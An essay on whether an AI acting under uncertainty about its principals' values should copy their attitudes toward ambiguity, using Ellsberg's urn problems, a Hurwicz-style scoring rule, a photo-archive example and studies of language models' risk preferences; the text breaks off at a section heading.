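# Should an AI's Pessimism About Uncertain Values Copy Human Ambiguity Attitudes?

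## Pessimism weights and attitudes to unknown odds

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. For example, we know the chance of heads on a fair coin, but not the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn whose contents nobody has counted. Many people prefer to bet on the coin even when they have no reason to think the urn is less favourable. Economists have studied this preference, called ambiguity aversion, since the early 1960s. Some people have the opposite preference, called ambiguity seeking.

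Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. An AI that acts on behalf of people, its principals, seldom has a complete account of what they want, so it needs a rule for how much weight to give the possibility that it has badly misunderstood them. One proposal is to measure how the principals respond to unknown odds and give the AI the same attitude. Whether that is wise depends on what such measurements capture, and on whether people's attitudes to bets on urns are relevant to uncertainty about values.

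### Why an AI may hold several accounts of what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of an engineer named Alice who is building a robot. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does, and the robot acts to maximise its score. Her function rewards reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass, and she tests it on ground that has only grass and dirt. If the robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought of, her formula doesn't score it in any meaningful way, and a robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

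Their remedy is to treat the formula as evidence about Alice's wishes, given the ground she had in mind when she wrote it. Roughly, the probability that she would write a given formula is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the value, by her true wishes, of the behaviour the formula produces on that ground, and β is how good a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true wishes. On lava-free ground, the same formula would serve Alice equally well whether she dreads lava or does not mind it. The robot therefore cannot tell from the formula which is true, and it keeps the odds it gave the two possibilities beforehand. In small simulated worlds, a robot that combined this inference with cautious planning went round the lava, while one that took the formula literally drove through it.

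Each surviving candidate is a value hypothesis, an account of what the principals want that assigns every outcome a utility (a number for how good it is). Such hypotheses can come from a designer's uncertainty about her own preferences as well as from ignorance of the person. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that the designer could write down her preferences exactly if she had long enough. Until she has done so, she does not know which specification is right, and her uncertainty amounts to a probability distribution over reward functions. They also distinguish bad results from catastrophic ones. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner worse off than having no robot, but the loss is hardly a catastrophe. They define catastrophe by how far the AI undoes the benefits that earlier human activity or good fortune had already secured.

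Averages can hide that kind of loss. Suppose a family asks an AI to sort out its photo archive, and the AI has three hypotheses about what the family cares about. The bold option is to delete every near-duplicate, and the safe option is to move them to a separate folder.

| Value hypothesis | Probability | Bold action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family wants space | 0.6 | 10 | 3 |
| The family wants order | 0.3 | 8 | 3 |
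| The family treasures every picture | 0.1 | -40 | 3 |
| Expected value | | 4.4 | 3 |

The expected value of the bold action is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (-40) = 4.4, against 3 for the safe one. An AI that follows the expected value rule, choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility, deletes the pictures. In doing so it accepts a one-in-ten chance of a serious and irreversible wrong. (The arithmetic also takes for granted that a 10 under one hypothesis measures the same amount of good as a 10 under another, which is a large assumption in itself.)

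Averaging in this way means planning as though a blend of the three accounts were true. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that when a robot maximises expected reward, the method is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, and so "disregards reward uncertainty while planning". That slightly overstates the problem, since the -40 does enter the sum, but the average ignores how spread out the values are. An action worth 4.4 under all three hypotheses would tie with the bold one.

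### The scoring rule

A simple way to bring the spread back in is to give extra weight to the extremes:

score = (1 - a - b) × expected value + b × worst value + a × best value

Here b is the pessimism weight and a is the optimism weight. Both are nonnegative, and they sum to at most 1. "Worst" and "best" mean the action's lowest and highest utility across only the value hypotheses on the AI's list. When a and b are both 0, the score is the action's expected value. When b is 1, only the worst value counts, so the AI picks the action whose worst value is highest, a rule called maximin.

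The best-case and worst-case terms come from Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed in 1951 to rank options by a weighted average of their best and worst cases, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. When a is 0, the score is a case of the maxmin expected utility model that Gilboa and Schmeidler described in 1989. In their model, a person holds a set of probability distributions and values each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them yields. Here the set contains every distribution that gives a share 1 - b to the AI's original probabilities and distributes the remaining share b in any way, so the lowest expected value comes from putting all of b on the worst hypothesis. Economists call the full three-part form a neo-additive capacity, which *Security Games with Ambiguous Beliefs of Agents* (2015) defines as a mixture of ordinary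 probability and a Hurwicz part.

The expected value term lets the AI's probabilities, however rough, affect how it ranks actions. Hurwicz was thinking of cases in which a person has no probabilities to work with. He showed that a few mild-looking conditions then force the person to be indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst cases. One condition is that it should not matter which states carry which payoffs, and another is that merging two states that the options do not distinguish should change nothing. This indifference would be odd for the family's AI, which does have probabilities. An action worth 10, -40 and -40 has the same extremes as the bold action, so a rule with a + b = 1 ranks the two equally, although the first brings disaster with probability 0.4 and the bold action with probability 0.1.

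In the example, very little pessimism is enough to change the choice. With a at 0, the bold action scores 4.4 - 44.4b, while the safe action scores 3 whatever b is. The two are equal when b = 1.4 / 44.4, or about 0.032. Above that, the AI takes the safe action and moves the pictures to the folder. A pessimism weight of 0.032 has the same effect as raising the probability of the third hypothesis from 0.10 to about 0.13 and shrinking the other two in proportion. Optimism offsets this only slightly, since with a at 0.1 the AI switches when b is about 0.044.

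More generally, when the safe action is worth the same under every hypothesis and a is 0, the switching point is the bold action's advantage in expected value divided by the difference between its expected value and its worst value. If the bold action's worst value in the table were 2 instead of -40, its expected value would rise to 8.6, and the AI would keep choosing it until b passed 0.85. So whether a given b is mild or severe depends on the case. A weight of 0.05 changes the AI's choice when the bold action would be a disaster under one hypothesis, but not when the hypotheses differ only in how pleased the family will be. Arguments about the right b are therefore mostly about cases where a disaster is possible.

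### Risk and ambiguity

A person facing risk does not know what will happen but does know the odds, as at a roulette table. Under ambiguity, the odds are unknown or too unreliable to use. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. But as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Knight thought that in a single case, people without measured odds would form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability.

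Standard AI agents do much the same. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that training an agent with memory across many tasks tends to produce a Bayes-optimal one, which averages over its uncertain hypotheses and acts as if the averaged odds were known. Such an agent is neutral towards ambiguity. To show the difference, they imagine a player choosing which of two transparent boxes of coloured marbles to draw from. The player can see the colours in both boxes but does not know what a blue marble is worth. An ambiguity-averse agent takes the box whose payoffs it knows. A Bayesian agent can instead assume that each blue marble is equally likely to be worth -1, 0 or +1, and then, if it cares only about averages, it is indifferent between the box with the blue marbles and one with a sure payoff of zero. Because the player is unsure what an outcome is worth,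 this game is closer to an AI's uncertainty about values than most urn experiments are.

On this definition, the photo archive is a case of risk if the AI can trust its probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a case of ambiguity if they are guesses. They usually will be guesses, because in the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues they depend on a starting distribution and an assumption about how competent a designer Alice is, and somebody has to choose both. Ambiguity can also shrink as evidence comes in. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe how the distributions an agent considers converge until taking the worst of them makes no difference.

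### Ellsberg's two problems

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described two problems which suggest that people do not treat unknown odds like known ones. The axioms are conditions on choice proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. If a person's choices meet them, an observer can describe that person as holding definite probabilities and maximising expected utility.

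The simpler problem has two urns, each with 100 balls, red or black. The proportions in Urn I are completely unknown, while Urn II has exactly 50 of each colour. A person wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather draw from Urn II whether they are betting on red or on black.

Let r be the probability that such a person gives to red in Urn I. Preferring Urn II for red means that r is below 0.5. Preferring Urn II for black means that 1 - r, the probability of black in Urn I, is below 0.5, so r is also above 0.5, which is a contradiction. The size of the prize and the person's feelings about money do not remove the contradiction, because the prize is the same in every bet. The small minority who prefer Urn I for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities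 reversed.

The other problem uses one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A very common pattern is to choose I over II and IV over III. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that red-or-yellow is less probable than black-or-yellow, and subtracting the probability of yellow from both makes red less probable than black. Again, no set of probabilities fits both choices. The pattern also breaks the axiom that Savage called the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so by that principle yellow should not affect the choice. It does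 for many people, because adding yellow to black turns an unknown chance into a known two-thirds.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but later experiments found the same general preference for known odds. Machina and Siniscalchi survey such studies of students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. Ellsberg was also struck by how deliberate the choices were. Several people who knew the axioms and had felt committed to them considered how their choices violated the axioms and decided to keep those choices. Savage was among them when Ellsberg last tested him.

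Ellsberg also proposed a rule that fits the common pattern, and it is the scoring rule with a at 0. The person forms a best estimate of the odds but also considers other distributions that seem reasonable. Each bet's score is its expected value under the best estimate, multiplied by the person's confidence in that estimate, plus its lowest expected value under any of the reasonable distributions, multiplied by one minus that confidence. In his worked example, the confidence is 1/4, so b is 3/4, and the $100 prize has a utility of 6. Bets I, II, III and IV score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which reproduces the usual choices. The worst case in this calculation is the worst composition of the urn. If Ellsberg had used the worst colour drawn instead, all four bets would have had the same worst result, $0, and the same best result, so no weight on extremes could have separated them. The possible compositions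 of the urn therefore correspond to the AI's value hypotheses.

His weight depends on the information a person has, so it is not a fixed trait. If someone draws a few sample balls, their confidence rises and b falls. With confidence at 3/4 instead of 1/4, bet II scores 1.5 and comes much closer to bet I. Anyone who wants to copy an attitude has to decide whether to copy the weight a person showed in one experiment or how that person's weight responds to evidence.

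### From choices to a number

Ellsberg observed that many people still prefer Urn II when it holds only 49 winning balls, but that they switch at some point as the known odds get worse. That switching point can be measured as a matching probability, which is the known chance of a prize that a person finds exactly as attractive as the same prize staked on an uncertain event. Suppose someone can win $100 if a ball drawn from the uncounted urn is red. She prefers a 50 per cent chance of $100 to the urn, prefers the urn to a 30 per cent chance, and is indifferent at 40 per cent, so her matching probability is 0.40. If she thought red and black equally likely and were neutral about ambiguity, it would be 0.50. *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) bases its survey method on a theorem that matching probabilities can capture ambiguity attitudes.

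If she regards every composition of the urn as possible, her chance of winning is 0 in the worst case and 1 in the best, and her estimate is 0.5. Under the scoring rule, her matching probability should then equal 0.5 + (a - b) / 2, so a matching probability of 0.40 means that b, the weight on the worst case, exceeds a, the weight on the best case, by 0.2. One such bet is enough to calculate only the difference between the weights. To estimate each weight separately, researchers need to test events of several likelihoods, and they summarize the answers in an aversion index and an insensitivity index.

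If the AI applied a person's ambiguity attitude to the photo archive, even a slight aversion would decide its choice. With b at 0.2 and a at 0, the bold action scores about -4.5, so the AI leaves the pictures alone. It would do the same for a person whose matching probability was 0.48, which gives a b of 0.04.

The pessimism weight b can represent either a temperament or a belief. Ellsberg called his subjects conservative rather than pessimistic, because they do not expect the worst and only choose as though it were somewhat more likely than they believe. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a proposal by Strat to read the weight on the worst case as the subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a study of whether to delegate to an AI that may be hostile, offers a similar reading, in which the weight is the probability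 that the AI is misaligned. Asking people about bets can reveal their temperament, but it is a poor way to find out whether an AI is misaligned.

There are three answers to whether an AI that is unsure of its principals' values should adopt the a and b that those principals show towards unknown odds. The first is yes, because an agent should take the chances that the people it serves would take, and their attitude to ambiguity is part of what they want. The second is that the AI should ignore those attitudes and maximise expected value, because Ellsberg-type choices are mistakes, or at least not preferences that an agent has reason to honour. The third is to set the weight by safety and evidence, according to how bad the worst hypothesis is and how far anyone can trust the AI's probabilities, regardless of the principals' attitudes to ambiguity.

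## The case for copying the principals' own attitudes

The argument for copying is that an agent choosing on another person's behalf should choose as she would herself, if she had time to reflect and knew what the agent knows. If she would rather keep a sure thing than gamble it on unknown odds, an agent that gambles it anyway substitutes its own judgment for hers. On this view, her dislike of unknown odds is a preference like her taste in food or her aversion to debt, and the agent should respect it even if the preference seems odd.

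Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) examine this argument in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, three linked papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They ask what attitude to risk should guide an AI that acts with little supervision. They focus almost entirely on known odds and set ambiguity aversion aside after a few sentences, but most of their reasons for and against copying people's attitudes also apply to ambiguity.

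### Attitudes to uncertainty as part of what people want

Their example is a pair of diners, Nate and Kate, who have the same tastes and the same beliefs. Both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one that takes reservations, and both think they have about an even chance of getting a table at the new place. By expected value, both should try the new place. Nate does, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would send Kate to the new restaurant too, even though she had decided against taking that risk.

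Kate is the more typical of the two. In an experiment by the economists Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, and only 13 to 29 per cent were risk neutral. So an agent that maximised expected value would often make choices its user would not.

That alone does not show that the agent should honour the attitude. Much depends on why the attitude matters to the person, and Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two accounts. On the instrumental account, which they attribute to the philosopher Lara Buchak, an attitude to risk is a strategy for getting what one values. For example, one traveller may reach the airport three hours early and another one hour early, even though they hate waiting equally and hate missing flights equally, because they differ only in how they try to avoid both. On the intrinsic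 account, a person likes or dislikes risk itself, or sees acting on her own attitude as part of who she is.

Suppose a cautious client learns that her financial adviser staked her retirement savings on a wild bet, which could have lost everything but happened to pay off. On the instrumental account, her caution was only a strategy for getting money, so she has lost nothing and is slightly richer. On the intrinsic account, she minded the risk itself, so the bet deprived her of something even though it won. The intrinsic account therefore favours copying her attitude to risk, while the instrumental account lets an agent use a better strategy if it has one.

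Most people would side with the client, but their sympathy may have little to do with her attitude to risk and more to do with the adviser never having asked her. That complaint still supports copying, because it is an objection to paternalism. On the definition Clatterbuck and colleagues use, paternalism is interfering with a person's capacity to set and pursue her own ends, without her consent, because you believe it will do her good. An agent does this if it replaces a person's attitude to risk with expected value because she will end up richer, whether her attitude was a strategy or something deeper. They think this reason against interfering can be outweighed in extreme cases but always carries some weight.

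The best support for copying people's attitudes toward unknown odds may be Ellsberg's informal evidence that several people, including Savage, kept choices they knew broke the axioms. This supports copying if an agent should adopt the attitude a person would keep on reflection, because these people had reflected on their choices. But they were few and unusually well informed, so their choices are weak evidence of what everyone else would decide.

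### Representatives and tools

The strength of the case for copying also depends on the agent's job. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. In the first, the agent is a proxy that represents its user and should reproduce her attitude to risk. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool for producing good outcomes, and its developers set its attitude to risk or keep it within limits.

| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
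|---|---|---|
| Whose attitude it has | The user's | One chosen by developers, often from a menu |
| How the user controls it | By calibrating it to herself | By choosing among tools with different attitudes |
| Why she can predict it | She knows herself, and the fit is good | She can read each tool's track record |
| Human parallel | Estate executor, press representative | Menu of retirement funds |

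Retirement funds illustrate the second model. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu of portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, in which the conservative portfolio holds 30 per cent stocks and the aggressive one holds 80 per cent. From 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year with a worst loss of 14 per cent, and the aggressive one 10 per cent a year with a worst loss of 44.4 per cent. A saver can choose between them without anybody measuring her attitude precisely, but the menu doesn't include a portfolio made up entirely of stocks.

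The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three possible rules for anyone who decides on another's behalf. A deferential rule tells the agent to adopt the other person's attitude. A required rule prescribes one attitude, which need not match either party's. A permissive rule allows any reasonable attitude, including the agent's own. Thoma has also asked whose attitude a machine should follow when it acts for many people.

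Deference to a person's own attitudes is most plausible when the AI acts as her representative. If an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in her name is much bolder or more timid than she is, it misrepresents her to everyone she deals with. She may also refuse to take responsibility for what it does. Doctors do not speak for their patients in this way, and few people think a doctor must order every test an anxious patient would like.

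The AI that sorts the family's photo archive does not fit neatly into either model. It looks like a tool because it speaks to nobody on the family's behalf, but the family owns the photos and would bear any loss. Since the AI hardly represents the family, the reason to follow their attitude has to come from the objection to paternalism.

### Which evidence about a person to trust

Copying also needs a procedure, which Clatterbuck and colleagues divide into eliciting a person's choices or judgments, fitting a model of the attitude behind them, and using the model to pick actions the person will approve of. A careful developer would add a test of the model on choices that weren't used to fit it.

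Each method of copying a person's attitudes needs a different kind of evidence. Imitation learning, in which an AI copies behaviour or infers the goals behind it, needs records of what the person did. Prompting needs a description in words. Preference modelling infers a reward function from a person's ratings of options, and for attitudes to risk it usually uses a series of choices between lotteries.

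Clatterbuck and colleagues trust the lottery choices least, particularly hypothetical ones. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than in hypothetical bets, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Results also vary with the method. People appear much more risk averse when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and even the order of subjects from most to least cautious changes. A developer could therefore be wrong about which of two users is more cautious.

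Blunter questions work better. Dohmen and colleagues asked 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general. The answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitude, and reports of smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation also helped to predict it. Answers about particular areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation. The other 40 per cent is large enough that an AI which learned a person's attitude from her investments could easily misjudge her attitude to medical treatment.

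Watching what people do is most valid when the AI will later do the same kind of thing, as when an investment assistant learns from someone's trading records. But those records may omit options the person considered and rejected. Averages for a population or demographic group can serve as a starting point, though using them treats each person as typical of their group.

Better data would not solve every problem, because no theory of risk fits everyone. Expected utility theory fails, and its rivals do better in some experiments and worse in others. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which a single simple utility curve cannot easily explain. A detailed model fitted to a few inconsistent answers will partly fit their noise, so Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer a coarser one. They propose asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them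 into five classes, and matching each class with an agent. In their illustration, the agent for the most cautious class gets its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the agent for the boldest class allows one hour. The agent can then learn from feedback in one area of life without applying what it learns to others.

They treat the proxy model sympathetically but end up favouring tools. They predict that matching people to ready-made classes may do better than learning each person's attitude from scratch, though they say their scheme needs more research. Their doubts are more about the precision of copying than about copying itself, since a five-class scheme still copies the user, though crudely.

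Clatterbuck and colleagues also separate a person's stated preferences, her revealed preferences (those that best explain her behaviour) and her deep preferences (those that would best satisfy her lasting values). The philosophical argument for copying appeals to something like deep preferences, since it concerns what a person would choose on reflection. But they set deep preferences aside as the hardest to elicit. Developers therefore have to hope that either stated or revealed preferences are close to what people would endorse on reflection.

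### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two directly in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, all with stated probabilities. Each subject then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices on the screen and at least a minute to write. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that these would be the benchmark. Subjects had a reason to write carefully because the AI's choices could determine their bonus.

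For each subject, Ellis and Huang tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with two kinds of information. It matched 74 per cent of the subject's new choices when it saw only the 13 earlier choices, and 71 per cent when it saw only the written instructions. With no information about the subject, it matched 65 per cent.

Out of 13 new choices, the AI got about 8.5 right with no information about the person, 9.2 from instructions and 9.6 from past choices. So most of its success had nothing to do with the individual, and past choices beat instructions by less than half a question per person. But only two suitably difficult choices were needed to do as well as the instructions. A standard economic model with a single measure of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75 per cent, so it is not obvious that the AI does better than older methods of fitting.

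Past choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and instructions for 28 per cent, while 27 per cent tied. A single answer out of 13 can move a subject from a tie into either group, so chance must account for part of this split. The advantage of past choices was clearer among subjects who often broke expected utility theory in the way Maurice Allais described, for example by preferring a sure prize to a good gamble and then reversing the preference when both became unlikely. Each such reversal went with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the match from instructions but only about 2.6 in the match from choices.

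People with unusual attitudes apparently find them hard to put into words. The written format was not the problem, because when Claude wrote a description of each subject's preferences from the 13 choices, an AI following that description matched 73 per cent, nearly as many as one that saw the choices. Letting people correct such a description might come closer to the reflective attitude than either method alone.

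Subjects also could not reliably tell which method suited them. Leaving ties aside, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not distinguishable from guessing. This is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to respect people's autonomy by letting them choose how the AI learns about them. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the models differed when a subject's choices and instructions pointed to different answers. Given both, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 per cent. Two companies' systems could therefore copy different attitudes from the same evidence about the same person.

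### What unknown odds add

None of this would tell an AI how its user feels about ambiguity. When a lottery's odds are known, only one set of odds is possible, so the best, worst and expected values are the same number. The weights a and b in the scoring rule then have no effect, so any values fit the choices equally well. Two people could answer all 26 of Ellis and Huang's questions identically even if one had a matching probability of 0.50 for Ellsberg's uncounted urn and the other 0.40. With those attitudes and no optimism, one would have the AI delete the family's near-duplicates and the other would not.

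The elicitation has to include bets with unknown odds and separate attitudes toward ambiguity from beliefs about the odds. A matching probability of 0.40 for red might mean only that the person thinks the urn holds few red balls. That is the likely explanation if her matching probability for black is 0.60, but if it is also 0.40, she dislikes the ambiguity. A general question about taking risks won't reveal this, since someone can bet boldly when the odds are known, as in roulette, and still be wary when they are unknown.

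Everyday behaviour is the best evidence of people's attitudes to risk, but it is harder to use for ambiguity because everyday choices seldom come with stated odds. A traveller who arrives very early at an unfamiliar airport may hate missing flights, expect long queues, or dislike not knowing how long the queues are, and watching her will not reveal which. The cleanest way to tell is to offer her carefully designed bets, but Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against this kind of evidence when the bets are hypothetical. Real payments would help, but few developers will want to pay every new user to take such bets.

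Developers would also have to decide how an AI should treat repeated bets. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would be more willing to accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a toss (they give $250, which is the combined gain from one head and one tail), and it becomes dependable over many tosses. An AI that makes thousands of small decisions may therefore serve a cautious person badly if it treats each one as she would treat a single bet.

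Repetition may not help when the odds are ambiguous. If all hundred bets depend on the same urn, and nobody has counted its balls, an unfavourable mix worsens the odds of every bet. Similarly, if the family treasures every picture, it will mind the hundredth deletion as much as the first.

### What a language model does when nobody sets the weight

An AI that doesn't copy anyone's attitude to ambiguity will still have one. It has to choose between deleting the pictures and moving them, and its choices across many such cases will imply some weight on the worst possibility. The practical question is what that weight will be if nobody chooses it.

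In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several open-weight language models (Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3) a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. In a typical prompt, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 balls in unspecified proportions, and drawing red from either urn paid the same prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people typically do. One version of Olmo3 looked neutral, but Tak and colleagues found that its choices mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

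The same kind of model behaved quite differently when the odds were known. When Tak and colleagues let the smaller Qwen3 reason at length before answering, it chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly by expected value. By default, it was nearly neutral towards risk but strongly preferred known odds, a combination its makers may never have intended.

The size of that preference is harder to establish. Tak and colleagues measured how often a model chose the known urn, not how much it would give up to avoid the unknown one. A model that always picked the higher score would choose the known urn every time, whether its b was 0.01 or 1. An experiment could distinguish these cases by making the known urn worse, with 24 red balls, then 20, then 15, and recording when the model switches to the unknown urn.

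Their design also pays only on red, so a model that treated red as the less likely colour would give the same answers without any ambiguity aversion. The results still show that these models do not split evenly when the prizes are equal. The models are also much smaller than the strongest current systems, whose defaults could differ.

A model's default attitude to ambiguity can also change. Tak and colleagues tried to make models act sad, since some studies find that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. Telling the smaller Qwen3 model to act sad made it slightly more averse, but adding a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations made it less averse, particularly when the prize was large. The larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically. When the odds were known, even a prompt describing mild fear stopped models from gambling at all. A developer who tried to copy a user's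 caution by describing it in a prompt could end up with a model far more cautious than the user.

Training changes attitudes as well. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 language models with five standard methods, repeating each task 100 times. In one task, a model received $10 and could stake any part of it on an asset, with a 67 per cent chance of losing the stake and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times as much. On the usual reading of these terms, each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor stakes all $10. Some models did, while others staked little or nothing. Each model was fairly consistent across tasks, but models from the same family could differ sharply, so a routine update might change an agent's attitude without anyone deciding that it should.

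To test whether alignment training was responsible, Ouyang and colleagues trained some of the models further on data meant to make them harmless, helpful and honest, then repeated the tests. Across five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, a 10 per cent rise in scores for ethical behaviour went with a 2 to 8 per cent fall in appetite for risk. This side effect of the training persisted even when the prompt told the models to be risk-loving. That suggests the easiest way to give a model its user's attitude, describing it in the prompt, may not work.

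These tests used known odds, so they do not show whether the same training raises b. A model's answer to a puzzle about urns also may not predict how it will treat unclear instructions from a family. But a developer who does not choose b has no reason to assume that the system will be neutral or that it will resemble its users. The copying view has a modest advantage here because it gives the developer a standard to compare the system's behaviour with.

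### Reckless principals

The usual objection to copying is that some people's attitudes are dreadful. A driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit should not have a car that does it for him. Clatterbuck and colleagues also imagine an AI investment assistant so risk-seeking that it puts all of a client's savings into lottery tickets and fashionable cryptocurrencies, and they doubt that a developer could responsibly offer it.

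The two cases differ in who gets hurt. The speeding car endangers other people, so the objection to paternalism doesn't apply, because paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good. A defender of copying can therefore accept limits that protect third parties without giving anything up. Those limits will sometimes restrain cautious people as well. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is so averse to being late that her car drives recklessly to get her there on time.

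The investor endangers mainly himself, so stopping him is paternalistic. One reply is that the AI should copy the attitude he would keep on reflection, and few people would reflectively endorse losing everything on lottery tickets. This reply is partly right, but it lets developers discard any attitude they dislike by calling it unreflective. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a more open arrangement, which they call deference with guardrails, in which the AI copies the user's attitude unless it falls outside limits the developer has set in advance. They think developers have their own reasons to set limits, because developers share responsibility for what their agents do and owe users a duty of care.

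When the user's attitude is unknown, they consider Buchak's default of assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude until there is evidence of another. In her example, a car pool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. He needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but he can stop to repair the belts and make them late without asking, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk.

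Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a financial planner more cautious than his client deprives her of likely gains, and that she can reasonably complain about that too. Treating the lost gain as less serious than a loss already assumes considerable risk aversion.

The photo archive shows a further problem that guardrails create for the copying view. Consider a principal who likes unknown odds and has a matching probability of 0.60, which the scoring rule can represent with an a of 0.2 and a b of 0. The bold action then scores 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.52 against 3 for the safe one, so a faithful copy deletes the near-duplicates. To stop it, the developer must raise his b to about 0.057. But a minimum of 0.057 for everyone also stops the AI deleting pictures for a principal who is neutral about ambiguity, with a b of 0, and for a slightly averse one with a b of 0.02, both of whom would have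 had them deleted. Only principals with a b above about 0.032 (with a at 0) would have kept the pictures anyway. The guardrail therefore determines what the AI does for all of these principals, and copying their attitudes has no effect.

Copying the principals' attitudes makes more difference when the worst hypothesis is less bad. Suppose the family has a partial backup, so that deletion is worth -5 instead of -40 if they treasure every picture. The bold action's expected value rises to 7.9, and the safe action wins only when b exceeds 0.38 (with a at 0). Under the same guardrail, the principals' own attitude now decides the outcome. The AI deletes the duplicates for a mildly averse family and keeps them for a family with a b of 0.5. It can follow people's own attitudes in a wide range of cases like this one. When the stakes are highest, the result depends on where the developer puts the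 limit, and Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that this will reflect the developer's own attitude to risk.

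## The case for ignoring ambiguity attitudes and using expected value

Some economists think ambiguity aversion is a mistake, like an error in addition, and an AI does not help people by copying their mistakes. If these economists are right, an AI should estimate the probability of each value hypothesis and take the action with the highest expected utility. In the scoring rule, a and b would then stay at 0, regardless of how the principals bet on urns.

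An AI that uses expected value can still be cautious. If losing pictures would be dreadful for the family, that outcome should have a very low utility, which can change the choice without any pessimism weight. If the utility is -100 instead of -40, the bold action's expected value falls to -1.6, and the AI moves the pictures to the folder. The expected value rule excludes only an extra penalty for not knowing the odds.

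Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) give the main statement of the view in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. *Economics and Philosophy* published the final version in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, along with several replies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attack a package of three claims: that Ellsberg's usual choices are rational, that theorists should relax the sure-thing principle to allow for them, and that a person's attitude to ambiguity is a matter of taste. The case for copying human ambiguity attitudes relies on the third claim.

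### From the sure-thing principle to a single probability

The choices people usually make in Ellsberg's problem violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a payoff that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. If the event that brings the shared payoff happens, the choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, that payoff is irrelevant.

Savage's other axioms require, among other things, that a person can rank any two options and that her rankings don't run in circles. If an AI should satisfy all of Savage's axioms, it needs one probability for each value hypothesis, with no extra weight on the worst one.

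A pessimism weight violates the principle only in some cases. In the photo archive, a small b had the same effect as a slightly higher probability that the family treasures every picture, and an AI that believed the higher figure would satisfy Savage. The conflict arises when different actions have different worst hypotheses, because the rule then adds probability to a different hypothesis depending on which action it is scoring.

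Someone who prefers Ellsberg's known odds can reject the principle outright, because the payoff on yellow does matter to her. An argument that assumes otherwise will not persuade her, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein try to show that her preference leads to choices she would regret. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who call a choice rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the decision to her without adding new information. People often fail this test when they judge an event less likely than one of its own special cases, and they feel embarrassed when they see why that is impossible.

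### A bet in two stages

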